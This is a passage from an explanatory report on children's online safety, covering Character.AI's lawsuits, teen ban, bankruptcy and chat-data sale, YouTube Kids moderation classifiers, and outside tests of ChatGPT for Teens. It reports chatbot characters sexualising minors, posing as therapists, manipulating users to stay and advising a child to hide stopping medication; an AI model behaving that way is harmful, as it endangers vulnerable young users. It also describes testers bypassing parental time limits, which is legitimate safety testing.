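That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had recently rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the company had knowingly offered a dangerous product to minors, that its characters had sexual conversations with her son and posed as therapists, and that nobody alerted his family when he wrote about suicide. The company announced new safety measures the same day, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line.

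No court decided whether the chatbot caused or contributed to his death. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes a mental breakdown "closely tied" to his relationship with the character. The conversations that his mother made public show a close attachment, but they can't show what would have happened without it. A therapist had also diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. A boy who is already struggling may turn to a chatbot for that reason, and the chatbot could still contribute to his breakdown.

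In December 2024 two more families sued Character.AI in Texas. One alleged that after a 17-year-old boy with autism complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that a girl had encountered sexual content on the service from the age of nine, when the minimum age was 13. In September 2025 lawyers filed three more suits, including one for the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had died by suicide in 2023.

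In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the families' cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, but did not publish the terms. The settlements spared the families a trial but meant that no jury would examine the evidence about what the chatbots had done.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Garcia's case produced one important ruling, on Character.AI's motion to dismiss the suit. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its characters write. It relied largely on its users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on whether a machine can have rights.

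In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over design defects, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

The company has a serious argument that its chatbots' replies are speech. People at Character.AI chose the training data and tuned the model to write in certain ways. The Supreme Court protects video games as speech, even though what appears on the screen depends partly on the player. The counterargument is that nobody intends a particular reply or knows of it before the user reads it, so it is hard to say who is expressing anything. If a court counted the replies as speech, the government could still regulate them,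 but it would need a much stronger justification for rules about their content.

The judge left open whether chatbots have free-speech rights, though news reports sometimes say she ruled that they have none. She was deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

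YouTube has a stronger position than Character.AI on both free speech and liability. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, though it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. YouTube can also rely on Section 230, which Character.AI did not use in its motion to dismiss. For other families, the most useful part of Conway's ruling is probably its treatment of the app as a product, because a court can find an age check inadequate without deciding whether anything the chatbot wrote is protected speech.

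### The suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, a day after news of the settlements. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges that the service encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and exposes minors to sexual conduct, violence and drug use. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Pennsylvania also sued in 2026, over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

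A state has advantages over a family in suing the company. It can ask a court to change how the service works for everyone, and under consumer protection law it can argue that the company misled the public, without having to prove what caused one child's death. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), its chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company by October. None of this is a finding of wrongdoing, and neither state's allegations had gone to trial when the company filed for bankruptcy.

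### Removing what reporters found

Journalists were also testing the service. In late 2024, Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism found characters that encouraged anorexia and self-harm, one whose public profile described it as having paedophilic tendencies, and others modelled on real school shooters. The company deleted the characters Futurism asked about, but similar ones stayed up. She revisited this work in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

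YouTube had responded to reporters in much the same way. Many of the characters' purposes were explicit in their names and profiles, so even a simple keyword search would have found them. Like the campaigners' 2015 list of YouTube videos, Futurism's examples cannot show how common the problem was, but they show that the company was missing easy cases.

Deleting a character also achieves less than deleting a video, because the character's author can write the page again in ten minutes and the model that produced its replies is still there. In March 2025 Garcia's lawyers found that users had made characters imitating her dead son. The company removed those too after the complaint.

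### The test with minors' accounts

Besides changing its list of characters, Character.AI introduced a separate, more cautious model for users under 18 in December 2024. In March 2025 it began offering parents weekly summaries that showed how long their teenagers spent on the app and which characters they talked to, but did not include the conversations.

Two US groups that campaign on children's online safety, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, then tested how Character.AI's chatbots responded to minors. Adults posing as minors spent 50 hours talking with 50 characters, using accounts registered to minors. In September 2025 the groups reported 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

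They classified 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to the user or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism or hate speech. In one conversation, a character based on Rey from *Star Wars* advised a supposed 13-year-old on how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

The total of 669 interactions does not show that an average teenager met something harmful every few minutes. Adults chose the characters and decided how to keep each conversation going, while a real 14-year-old might have picked a homework helper or left after two minutes. One bad conversation can add dozens of interactions to the total, and a character that begs the user to stay counts the same as one that makes a sexual advance. The company replied that the groups had not consulted it before publishing and that it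 had invested heavily in safety.

Still, age assurance could not have fixed the failures found in the test. The accounts carried minors' ages, and the company had already built a model specially for minors, but the harmful interactions happened anyway. Of those interactions, 44% were sexual, a category the filters were presumably meant to catch among the first.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

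On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until it ended these chats for minors on 25 November. It said it would identify minors with its own age model and an outside verification service. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors made up less than 10% of users.

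Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, which is interactive fiction in which the reader chooses between options. This brings the product closer to television, because a company can restrict a story much more tightly than a free conversation. The company called its changes "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' measures, which was true at the time.

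The ban may have taken longer than the announcement suggested. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company's later bankruptcy declaration describes a process of several months, beginning in October 2025, that "eventually" ended minors' access. Some teenagers probably kept chatting into 2026, and presumably so did those who had given an adult's birth year and whom the age model missed.

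### Where did the teenagers go?

Nobody appears to have tracked the teenagers who lost access, so the available evidence is indirect. This gap matters because a ban does little good if they simply move to a service with weaker safeguards.

The ban probably affected around two million people in the United States. Pew's autumn 2025 survey, taken shortly before the ban, found that 9% of US teenagers used Character.AI, which is roughly 1.9 million people. The company's records contain 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. The two figures are reassuringly close, though they measure different things, since some accounts are old and some teenagers lied about their age.

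Most of these teenagers could turn to other chatbots. In the same survey, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT. Other companion apps were also growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. That revenue presumably came mostly from adults, and the growth began long before the ban, so it does not show that teenagers moved to these apps.

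Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in January 2026, according to the Kentucky complaint, but 12 million in October, according to the declaration. If minors really were under a tenth of users, losing all of them would explain only about two million of the eight million drop. Adults may have left too, many because of the age checks or the advertisements, or many of the users counted as adults may have been teenagers. The earlier figure may also have been out of date, because the company had been reporting 20 million since early 2024.

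### What the conversations cost

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut down the service if it found no buyer. The next day its new chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration with unusually detailed figures on the economics of a companion chatbot.

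Computing was Character.AI's largest cost. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. The company saved money partly by renting cheaper chips and partly by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own from scratch.

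Revenue stayed far below the 2025 cost, peaking at $5.3 million a month. About half of that came from subscriptions at $9.99 a month and half from advertisements, which the company introduced only in mid-2025. The table shows these amounts divided by the 12 million monthly users given in the declaration.

| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2025 | $10.0 million | 83 cents |
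| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million | 58 cents |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising, August 2026 | $2.5 million | 21 cents |

The first row is the least certain. If the company still had 20 million users in 2025, computing cost it 50 cents per user that year, which is still more than the 44 cents per user it earned in its best month.

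Character.AI made money on its subscribers but lost money on nearly all its other users. Its subscription revenue of $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers at full price, or 2.3% of users, and somewhat more if some had discounts. Advertising covered $2.5 million of the $7 million monthly computing bill. To cover the rest, the company would have needed about 450,000 full-price subscribers, or 3.8% of users, even before staff and legal costs. It was therefore under strong pressure to turn free users into paying ones.

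An hour of chat also cost the company more in computing than it earned from advertisements. According to the declaration, active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the service, or up to 60 hours a month. At 60 hours a month, each hour cost about one cent in computing and earned about a third of a cent from advertisements. If people used the service on fewer days, both amounts would be higher, but computing would still cost nearly three times what advertisements brought in. By contrast, at the made-up rates used earlier for YouTube, an hour of viewing earns ten cents and costs far less than that to deliver.

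A limit on free users' time would therefore have saved Character.AI money, at least in the short run. The company also does not appear to have lost a profitable teenage audience because of safety measures. Subscription revenue reached its highest level nine months after the announced end of minors' chat, and advertising revenue kept growing.

The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Adams cited legal costs and investors' worries about litigation. However, Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. The timing supports this, since subscriptions were bringing in only about $0.6 million a month in January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued. The lawsuits probably made it harder to find investors willing to keep covering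 the company's losses, as investors in other AI companies have done.

The company's collapse also affected its safeguards. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* that Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and 18 remained to run the app. Earlier in the year, Character.AI had promised closer monitoring of conversations and better help for users who mentioned self-harm. Eighteen people probably could not do much of that for 12 million users.

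### Selling the chats

A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, and Character.AI's assets included years of private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the planned sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would also include IP addresses, other metadata and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

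Some users had written about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders to characters that called themselves therapists. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which one such character promised the user confidentiality. A YouTube watch history can be embarrassing, but it rarely contains such disclosures.

The argument over the data began within days of the filing. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, and a group of states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

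In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as its opening bidder. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder offered $10 million under an agreement that did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge refused to approve the bid on those terms. The company then identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

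Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and that COPPA forbids sharing data about children under 13 without a parent's consent. COPPA is of limited help here because Character.AI's minimum age was 13 and most of the 2.1 million accounts are presumably registered with teenagers' ages. The states relied on state law for those accounts, and they asked the court to exclude minors' chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

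They got at least part of what they wanted. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the brand and the models with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The company said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The buyer will receive adults' chats, so that those users can continue their conversations. The court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled hearings for 7 and 8 December.

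Leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement, but it leaves two gaps. A 12-year-old who typed in a false birth year may still count as an adult, in which case her chats will go to the buyer. And someone who confided in a character at 16, in 2023, is an adult now. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, but the company's announcement mentions only accounts belonging to users under 18. Jones also raises the possibility that the company built its models with data it had no right to use. Deleting an account would not remove what a model had learned from it.

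### How the order of events compares with YouTube's

YouTube and Character.AI went through the same steps in roughly the same order.

| | YouTube Kids | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opens to minors | February 2015 | September 2022 |
| First major complaint | May 2015, to the FTC | October 2024, Garcia's lawsuit |
| Deletes what outsiders report, while similar items stay up | From late 2017 | From late 2024 |
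| Strongest measure | April 2018: verified channels only, if parents choose | November 2025: no open-ended chat for users it identifies as minors |

In both cases the strongest measure came 38 months after the opening. The matching interval is a coincidence, but the similar sequence of steps before it is not. Each company first tried to keep its product as it was and filter out the worst content. YouTube withdrew advertising and deleted videos, and Character.AI added pop-ups and a more cautious model. Outsiders kept finding harmful material, and each company then adopted a measure that did not require judging every video or reply.

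Character.AI moved faster than YouTube once the complaints began. It took 13 months to get from the first lawsuit to the ban, while YouTube took nearly three years to get from the FTC complaint to verified channels. Character.AI was being sued by grieving parents and had no obvious Section 230 defence, whereas YouTube in 2015 faced a letter to a regulator.

Character.AI also had less to lose from its ban than YouTube would have. Minors were a small part of its audience, and most users cost it more than they brought in. YouTube's youngest viewers watch for hours and earn it advertising money, so it gave their parents a safer setting and kept the wider catalogue available. A company in YouTube's position is unlikely to copy the ban voluntarily.

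The ban may not last as long as YouTube's curated modes, which one company has run since 2018. Smirks and Pangs has said it will follow Character.AI's safety standards, and the states want the court to make safeguards a condition of the sale.

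## Detecting disturbing children's videos automatically

YouTube's fixes in 2017 and 2018 relied heavily on software to find the bad videos, but the company said little about how often that software was wrong. After the scandal, outside researchers built their own classifier and measured how well it worked. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva et al., 2019; final version 2020) studied videos aimed at toddlers, defined as children aged one to five. Its classifier is primitive by today's standards, but the study is still useful because the researchers ran the classifier on YouTube itself and then checked some of its decisions by hand.

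### Collecting and labelling the videos

The researchers took search terms and channel names from a Reddit forum where people exposed Elsagate videos, and more search terms from a forum that listed full cartoons. They added random videos and the most popular videos in five countries. This gave them about 12,000 starting videos. They then collected each video's top ten recommendations and repeated this for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 videos.

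For each of about 5,000 videos, two of the researchers and one of 76 undergraduates each chose one of four labels. The video received the label that most of them chose.

| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Fit for toddlers and likely to interest them, such as nursery rhymes | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at toddlers, but with frightening scenes, sexual hints, abuse or similar content | 929 |
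| Restricted | Unfit for anyone under 17, but not aimed at toddlers | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Acceptable for its audience, but of no interest to toddlers, such as a pop video | 1,936 |

The researchers left out the 4% of videos on which all three people disagreed. Overall agreement was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers, who had more practice, reached only 0.69 between themselves. Agreement is difficult partly because judging whether a video is "disturbing" requires guessing whom it is for. A cartoon injection could count as disturbing in a video for three-year-olds and irrelevant in one for ten-year-olds.

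### What the classifier used

The classifier was a neural network that used a video's title, thumbnail, tags (keywords the uploader adds to help people find the video), and statistics such as views, likes, length and the number of bad words in the description. It did not use the images or sound of the video itself.

The classifier chose the right label 64.0% of the time with all four inputs and 63.6% of the time with the thumbnail alone, so the other three inputs added almost nothing. Relying on the thumbnail is a weakness because the uploader picks it and can easily change it.

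The researchers then made the task easier by merging "suitable" and "irrelevant" into one category, "appropriate", and the other two labels into "inappropriate". They retrained the classifier on these two categories, and it was right 84.3% of the time.

### What 84.3% accuracy means

Of the labelled videos, 71.9% were appropriate, so a program that called every video appropriate would have been right for the same share and caught no inappropriate ones. One of the simpler methods the researchers tried for comparison did almost the same, labelling 71.8% of videos correctly and catching 2.9% of the inappropriate ones. The main classifier made a little over half as many errors as a program that called every video appropriate.

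Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors were harmless videos wrongly flagged and how many were disturbing ones missed. The paper reports 82.1% precision (the share of flags that are correct) and 89.0% recall (the share of inappropriate videos caught). If both figures described the inappropriate videos, accuracy would have been about 91%. They are probably averages of some kind, and they don't show how many inappropriate videos the classifier missed.

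The test set also had a much higher share of disturbing videos than YouTube does, because the researchers had searched for them. When they ran the classifier on their whole collection, it flagged 1.05% of the 233,337 videos reached from the Elsagate forum and 0.45% of the 154,957 reached from the cartoon forum. If it had wrongly flagged even 5% of harmless videos, it would have flagged about 5% of the collection. It must therefore have flagged ordinary videos much less readily than its test score suggests, and a classifier that flags less readily usually misses more disturbing ones.

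### The simulated toddler

To estimate how often a child would come across a disturbing video, the researchers wrote a program that imitated a toddler clicking at random. It searched YouTube for a term, opened one of the first ten results, and then kept choosing a random recommendation until it had taken ten steps. It did this 100 times for each search term, and the classifier labeled every video the program opened.

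At least one flagged video appeared in 3.5% of these walks when the search terms came from Elsagate titles with the offensive words removed, and in 1.3% when they came from ordinary cartoons. For Peppa Pig searches the figure was 2.9%, and in most of those cases (2.3% of walks) a flagged video had already appeared at the first step. The search and the first click therefore seem to have mattered more than a long chain of recommendations.

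The researchers then inspected all 338 flagged videos and found that 84.6% were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had not flagged and found that about five (1.6%) were disturbing.

At a rate of 1.6%, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos among the 176,619, while it correctly flagged fewer than 300. On these figures, it caught only about 9% of the disturbing videos that the simulated toddler encountered. The 1.6% estimate rests on only five videos, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 4%. Even at 0.5%, the classifier missed about three times as many disturbing videos as it caught.

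The 3.5% and 1.3% figures are therefore probably much too low. If 1.6% of videos were disturbing and they were spread evenly, about 15% of ten-video walks would include one. Real toddlers don't click at random, though, and many watch whatever autoplay plays next. The simulation also ran on the main YouTube site, because YouTube gave researchers no tool for collecting videos from the children's app.

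### What YouTube had already removed

On 10 May 2019 the researchers checked which of their labelled videos were still online. YouTube or the uploaders had removed 20.5% of the disturbing ones. But 9.65% of the suitable videos had gone too, so some of the disturbing ones had probably disappeared for unrelated reasons, such as copyright. YouTube had put an age limit on 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained, which left about three quarters of all the disturbing videos open to anyone.

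The average disturbing video was 942 days old, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find it. The researchers found most of these videos by starting from a public forum that existed to expose them, which YouTube's staff could also have read. YouTube could fairly object, however, that a video can upset a toddler without breaking its rules.

### Why the task is hard

Disturbing videos are hard to detect automatically because they imitate suitable ones. In the part of the labelled set that came from the Elsagate forum, 78.6% of the videos with "Peppa" in the title were disturbing, but a filter that blocked the word would also block the official series. The two kinds of video also shared many tags. Thumbnails can make disturbing videos look suitable and suitable videos look disturbing. All the videos from the cartoon forum whose thumbnails Google's image software marked as violent were suitable,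 and showed things like Tom hitting Jerry. Viewers' votes did not help either, because disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than suitable ones, which the researchers took as a sign of manipulation.

Disagreement among trained labellers about whether a video is disturbing limits any classifier trained on their labels. The classifier learns from inconsistent examples, and nobody can say for certain whether its answer on a disputed video is wrong.

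Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *SNIFR*, report that some uploaders also adapt by hiding harmful material in a few frames so that automated checks will miss it. Even without deliberate hiding, most of a bad video may be harmless. Khan, Qaisar and colleagues (2023), in *Malicious or Benign?*, cut 1,281 ten-second clips from channels chosen as sources of harmful cartoons. People labelled these clips and another 594 from reputable channels, and classed only 519 of the combined set as harmful.

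### One million videos

Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that 1% of a million new videos are disturbing, but that the classifier is right only 90% of the time on both disturbing and harmless videos. It catches 9,000 disturbing videos, misses 1,000 and wrongly flags 99,000 harmless ones. About 8% of its flags are correct, down from 16% in the earlier example. The 90% figure is a reasonable assumption, since *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) reviews an early classifier for YouTube Kids with that accuracy.

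The 1% figure depends on what counts as harmful. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) found that 36.0% of 719 short videos aimed at children were unsafe, under a broad definition that included "problematic" videos as well as distressing ones. If 36% of videos were unsafe, about 84% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

A company can also set the classifier to flag only videos it rates as very likely to be disturbing. Most flags are then correct, but the classifier misses most of the disturbing videos, which is roughly what happened with the simulated toddler.

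People could also check the flags. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) report the cost of human review in *AI vs. Human Moderators*. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. Zefr's professional reviewers labelled 1,500 videos for $974, or about 65 cents each, watching at most the first minute. The reviewers found 97% of the videos they were looking for and wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the rest, a rate calculated from the published figures. The table applies these rates to the million videos.

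| Method | Videos children can watch | Disturbing ones among them | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything the classifier flags | 892,000 | 1,000 | None |
| People check the flagged videos | 989,000 | 1,300 | $70,000 |
| People check all the videos | 966,000 | 300 | $650,000 |
| People check 20,000 videos, and children see only those they approve | 19,300 | 6 | $13,000 |

Having reviewers check the flagged videos mostly helps uploaders. The reviewers restore nearly all of the 99,000 harmless videos, but they cannot find the 1,000 disturbing ones that the classifier missed, and they wrongly clear a few hundred more.

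A pre-approved list is as safe per video as checking everything and takes a fiftieth of the work, because staff only have to find enough good videos rather than every bad one. If the classifier screened the 20,000 candidates before staff reviewed them, and people and software made different mistakes, the list would contain on average less than one disturbing video. A child who watched 20 videos a day would need more than two and a half years to finish the list.

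The list's main drawback is that it would leave out about 970,000 harmless videos, including many that some child would have loved. Small channels and creators working in less common languages would probably suffer most. The $13,000 figure is also too low if the videos are long. At the same rate, watching all of an hour-long compilation would cost about $39. Approving whole channels is cheaper, but then nobody checks the new uploads.

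When a company removes videos after the fact, an unchecked video stays available until somebody notices it, which often took years in the 2019 study. A pre-approved list keeps an unchecked video out until somebody clears it, so a backlog delays harmless cartoons instead of exposing children to disturbing ones. A chatbot company could approve a fixed story in advance, but not a reply in open conversation.

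Checking everything by hand has also become harder since 2019. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people now generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos a year. Presumably only a small share reach YouTube. If 1% did, having a person check each one for a minute would cost at least $40 million a year. Google could afford that, but it would cover only the first minute of each AI video and none of the other videos on the site.

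### Later classifiers

The obvious improvement was to analyze the video itself. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) did this with frames and motion data from 1,396 Elsagate videos and 1,898 harmless ones. Reported accuracy rose, but some of the test sets were easy. Khan and colleagues examined a collection that other researchers had published in 2022 and found that most of the "inappropriate" videos they checked were news, films and television shows. Software can distinguish a news studio from a cartoon without detecting what frightens children.

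They therefore made a harder test that contained only cartoons and cartoon-like video games. Their best model correctly classified 97.9% of the clips it had trained on but only 77.9% of new ones. About two thirds of the labelled clips were harmless, so this was not far above the score for calling every clip harmless. However, they defined harmful broadly, including loud music and fast, repetitive motion.

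Since then, companies have moved to multimodal models, which process pictures, text and often sound together. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou reported one of the best results. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, which caught 84.6% of harmful videos and correctly passed 98.1% of harmless ones. On the test set, 97% of its flags were correct. If it did equally well on the million videos above, it would catch 8,460 disturbing videos and wrongly flag about 18,800 harmless ones, so 31% of its flags would be correct, nearly four times the first classifier's 8%.

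The model would probably do worse in practice. The test contained 1,000 videos, 422 of them harmful, and the company kept only those on which its labellers agreed. The harmless ones came from a list of high-quality videos that hardly anyone disliked, and the harmful ones had drawn many reports, dislikes or angry comments. Videos in between, which are the hardest to judge, were largely missing. The model also uses viewers' comments, which a new video does not have. The test covered every kind of rule-breaking on the platform, with no separate score for children's videos.

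Kuaishou also tested the model with real users. Viewer reports fell by 19% in one part of the service and 24% in another, but Kuaishou applied the model only to videos that viewers had already reported more than five times.

Machine screening has become cheap. ByteDance, which created TikTok, built a model that writes a description of each video for other software to judge. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's running cost at $180 per million videos, compared with more than $3,000 for commercial models. In a simulation, the new system cut the share of views that went to undetected rule-breaking videos from 0.255% to 0.146%. ByteDance's measure of wrongful flags fell from 35.4% to 22.3%, which is still high. If the 0.146% held for a child who watched 20 videos a day, that child would see an undetected rule-breaking video about every five weeks, though this again counts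 violations of all kinds. The model's descriptions mentioned only 54% of the rule-breaking details that people had noted in the company's test videos.

General-purpose models can do the work without special training. In the Zefr comparison, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of it scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. Human reviewers scored 0.98. The models cost two to four cents a video, compared with 65 cents for human reviewers. But the children's part of the test covered whether a video was aimed at children, not whether it would upset them. Some mistakes would matter a great deal in a children's app. For example, Gemini models labelled adult videos about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys".

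*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to YouTube's present problem. The researchers collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese app RedNote. Three experts in child education then labelled the risks to children aged about three to six, choosing from 26 labels in six groups, from distorted bodies to dangerous behaviour that a child might copy.

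| Model | F1, six groups | F1, 26 labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| The same open model with the researchers' method | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The method uses several copies of the model. One generates questions about the video, such as "Is anyone near a fire?", another answers them from the frames, and a third decides whether to continue. This made a small model nearly as good as Gemini. The commercial models in the test are older than the best ones now available, which would probably score higher.

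All the videos in the set had a label or tag saying they were AI-generated, which many uploaders leave out. Distorted bodies were among the most common risks, and these are easier to spot than a cruel plot. The method also made familiar mistakes, flagging a harmless cartoon pig's stiff movements as a danger and missing a harmful image that appeared only for a moment. It samples 64 frames spread evenly across each video, or about one every nine seconds in a ten-minute cartoon. An uploader who knows this can put harmful images between the sampled frames.

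## ChatGPT for Teens and the outside tests of it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors nine months earlier, but OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers and tried to make it safer. Its choice affects many more people, because ChatGPT has several times as many teenage users as Character.AI had.

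The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the most detailed outside test so far, describes the new version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. OpenAI turns these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The new version has no app or model of its own.

### What the teen mode changes

The most important changes concern how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. OpenAI also forbids first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. Further safeguards cover self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit material. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

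*Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) slightly overstates the restrictions in its headline. A teenager can still write to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and the model is supposed to refuse dangerous requests and direct the teenager to people who can help.

The teen mode also reminds users to take breaks and that ChatGPT is an AI. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down. Since the launch, they can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode, an older feature that gives hints instead of answers. Both are easy to get around. The institute's testers bypassed Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone and left Study mode by deleting a short prefix from the message box.

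### How OpenAI decides who is under 18

Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teen mode. For everyone else, OpenAI has used a machine learning model since January 2026 that estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of their account, the times of day they are active, how they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. When the user's age is uncertain, the system should choose the safer setting, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*.

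An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor gets the teen restrictions and can have them removed by proving their age to an outside verification company. A minor mistaken for an adult gets ordinary ChatGPT without the teen safeguards, and may see advertisements, which OpenAI says it does not show to teenagers. Children under 13 are not supposed to use ChatGPT, but if the system recognises an 11-year-old as a minor, it presumably puts her in the mode designed for 13- to 17-year-olds.

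The institute tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats, writing about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen mode.

A week may be too short to test a system that depends partly on users' habits, and a handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate. OpenAI also has reason not to believe every statement about age, since adults write stories in a child's voice and parents type questions for their children. But someone who discusses middle school for a week and says she is 13 is about as easy a case as the system will get. The company could at least ask her to confirm her age.

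### Alerts to parents

A parent gets alerts only after linking their account to their teenager's, which the teenager has to agree to and can undo at any time. If OpenAI's systems flag a conversation about suicide, self-harm or violence, the company aims to alert the parent within an hour by email, text message or notification. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders in August and switched them on in September.

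Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, had already found in October 2025 that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late.

For the 2026 test, the institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The testers were explicit about these crises from the first few messages, but no parent received an alert.

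Two accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Both belonged to supposed 13-year-olds.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Under an hour for each |

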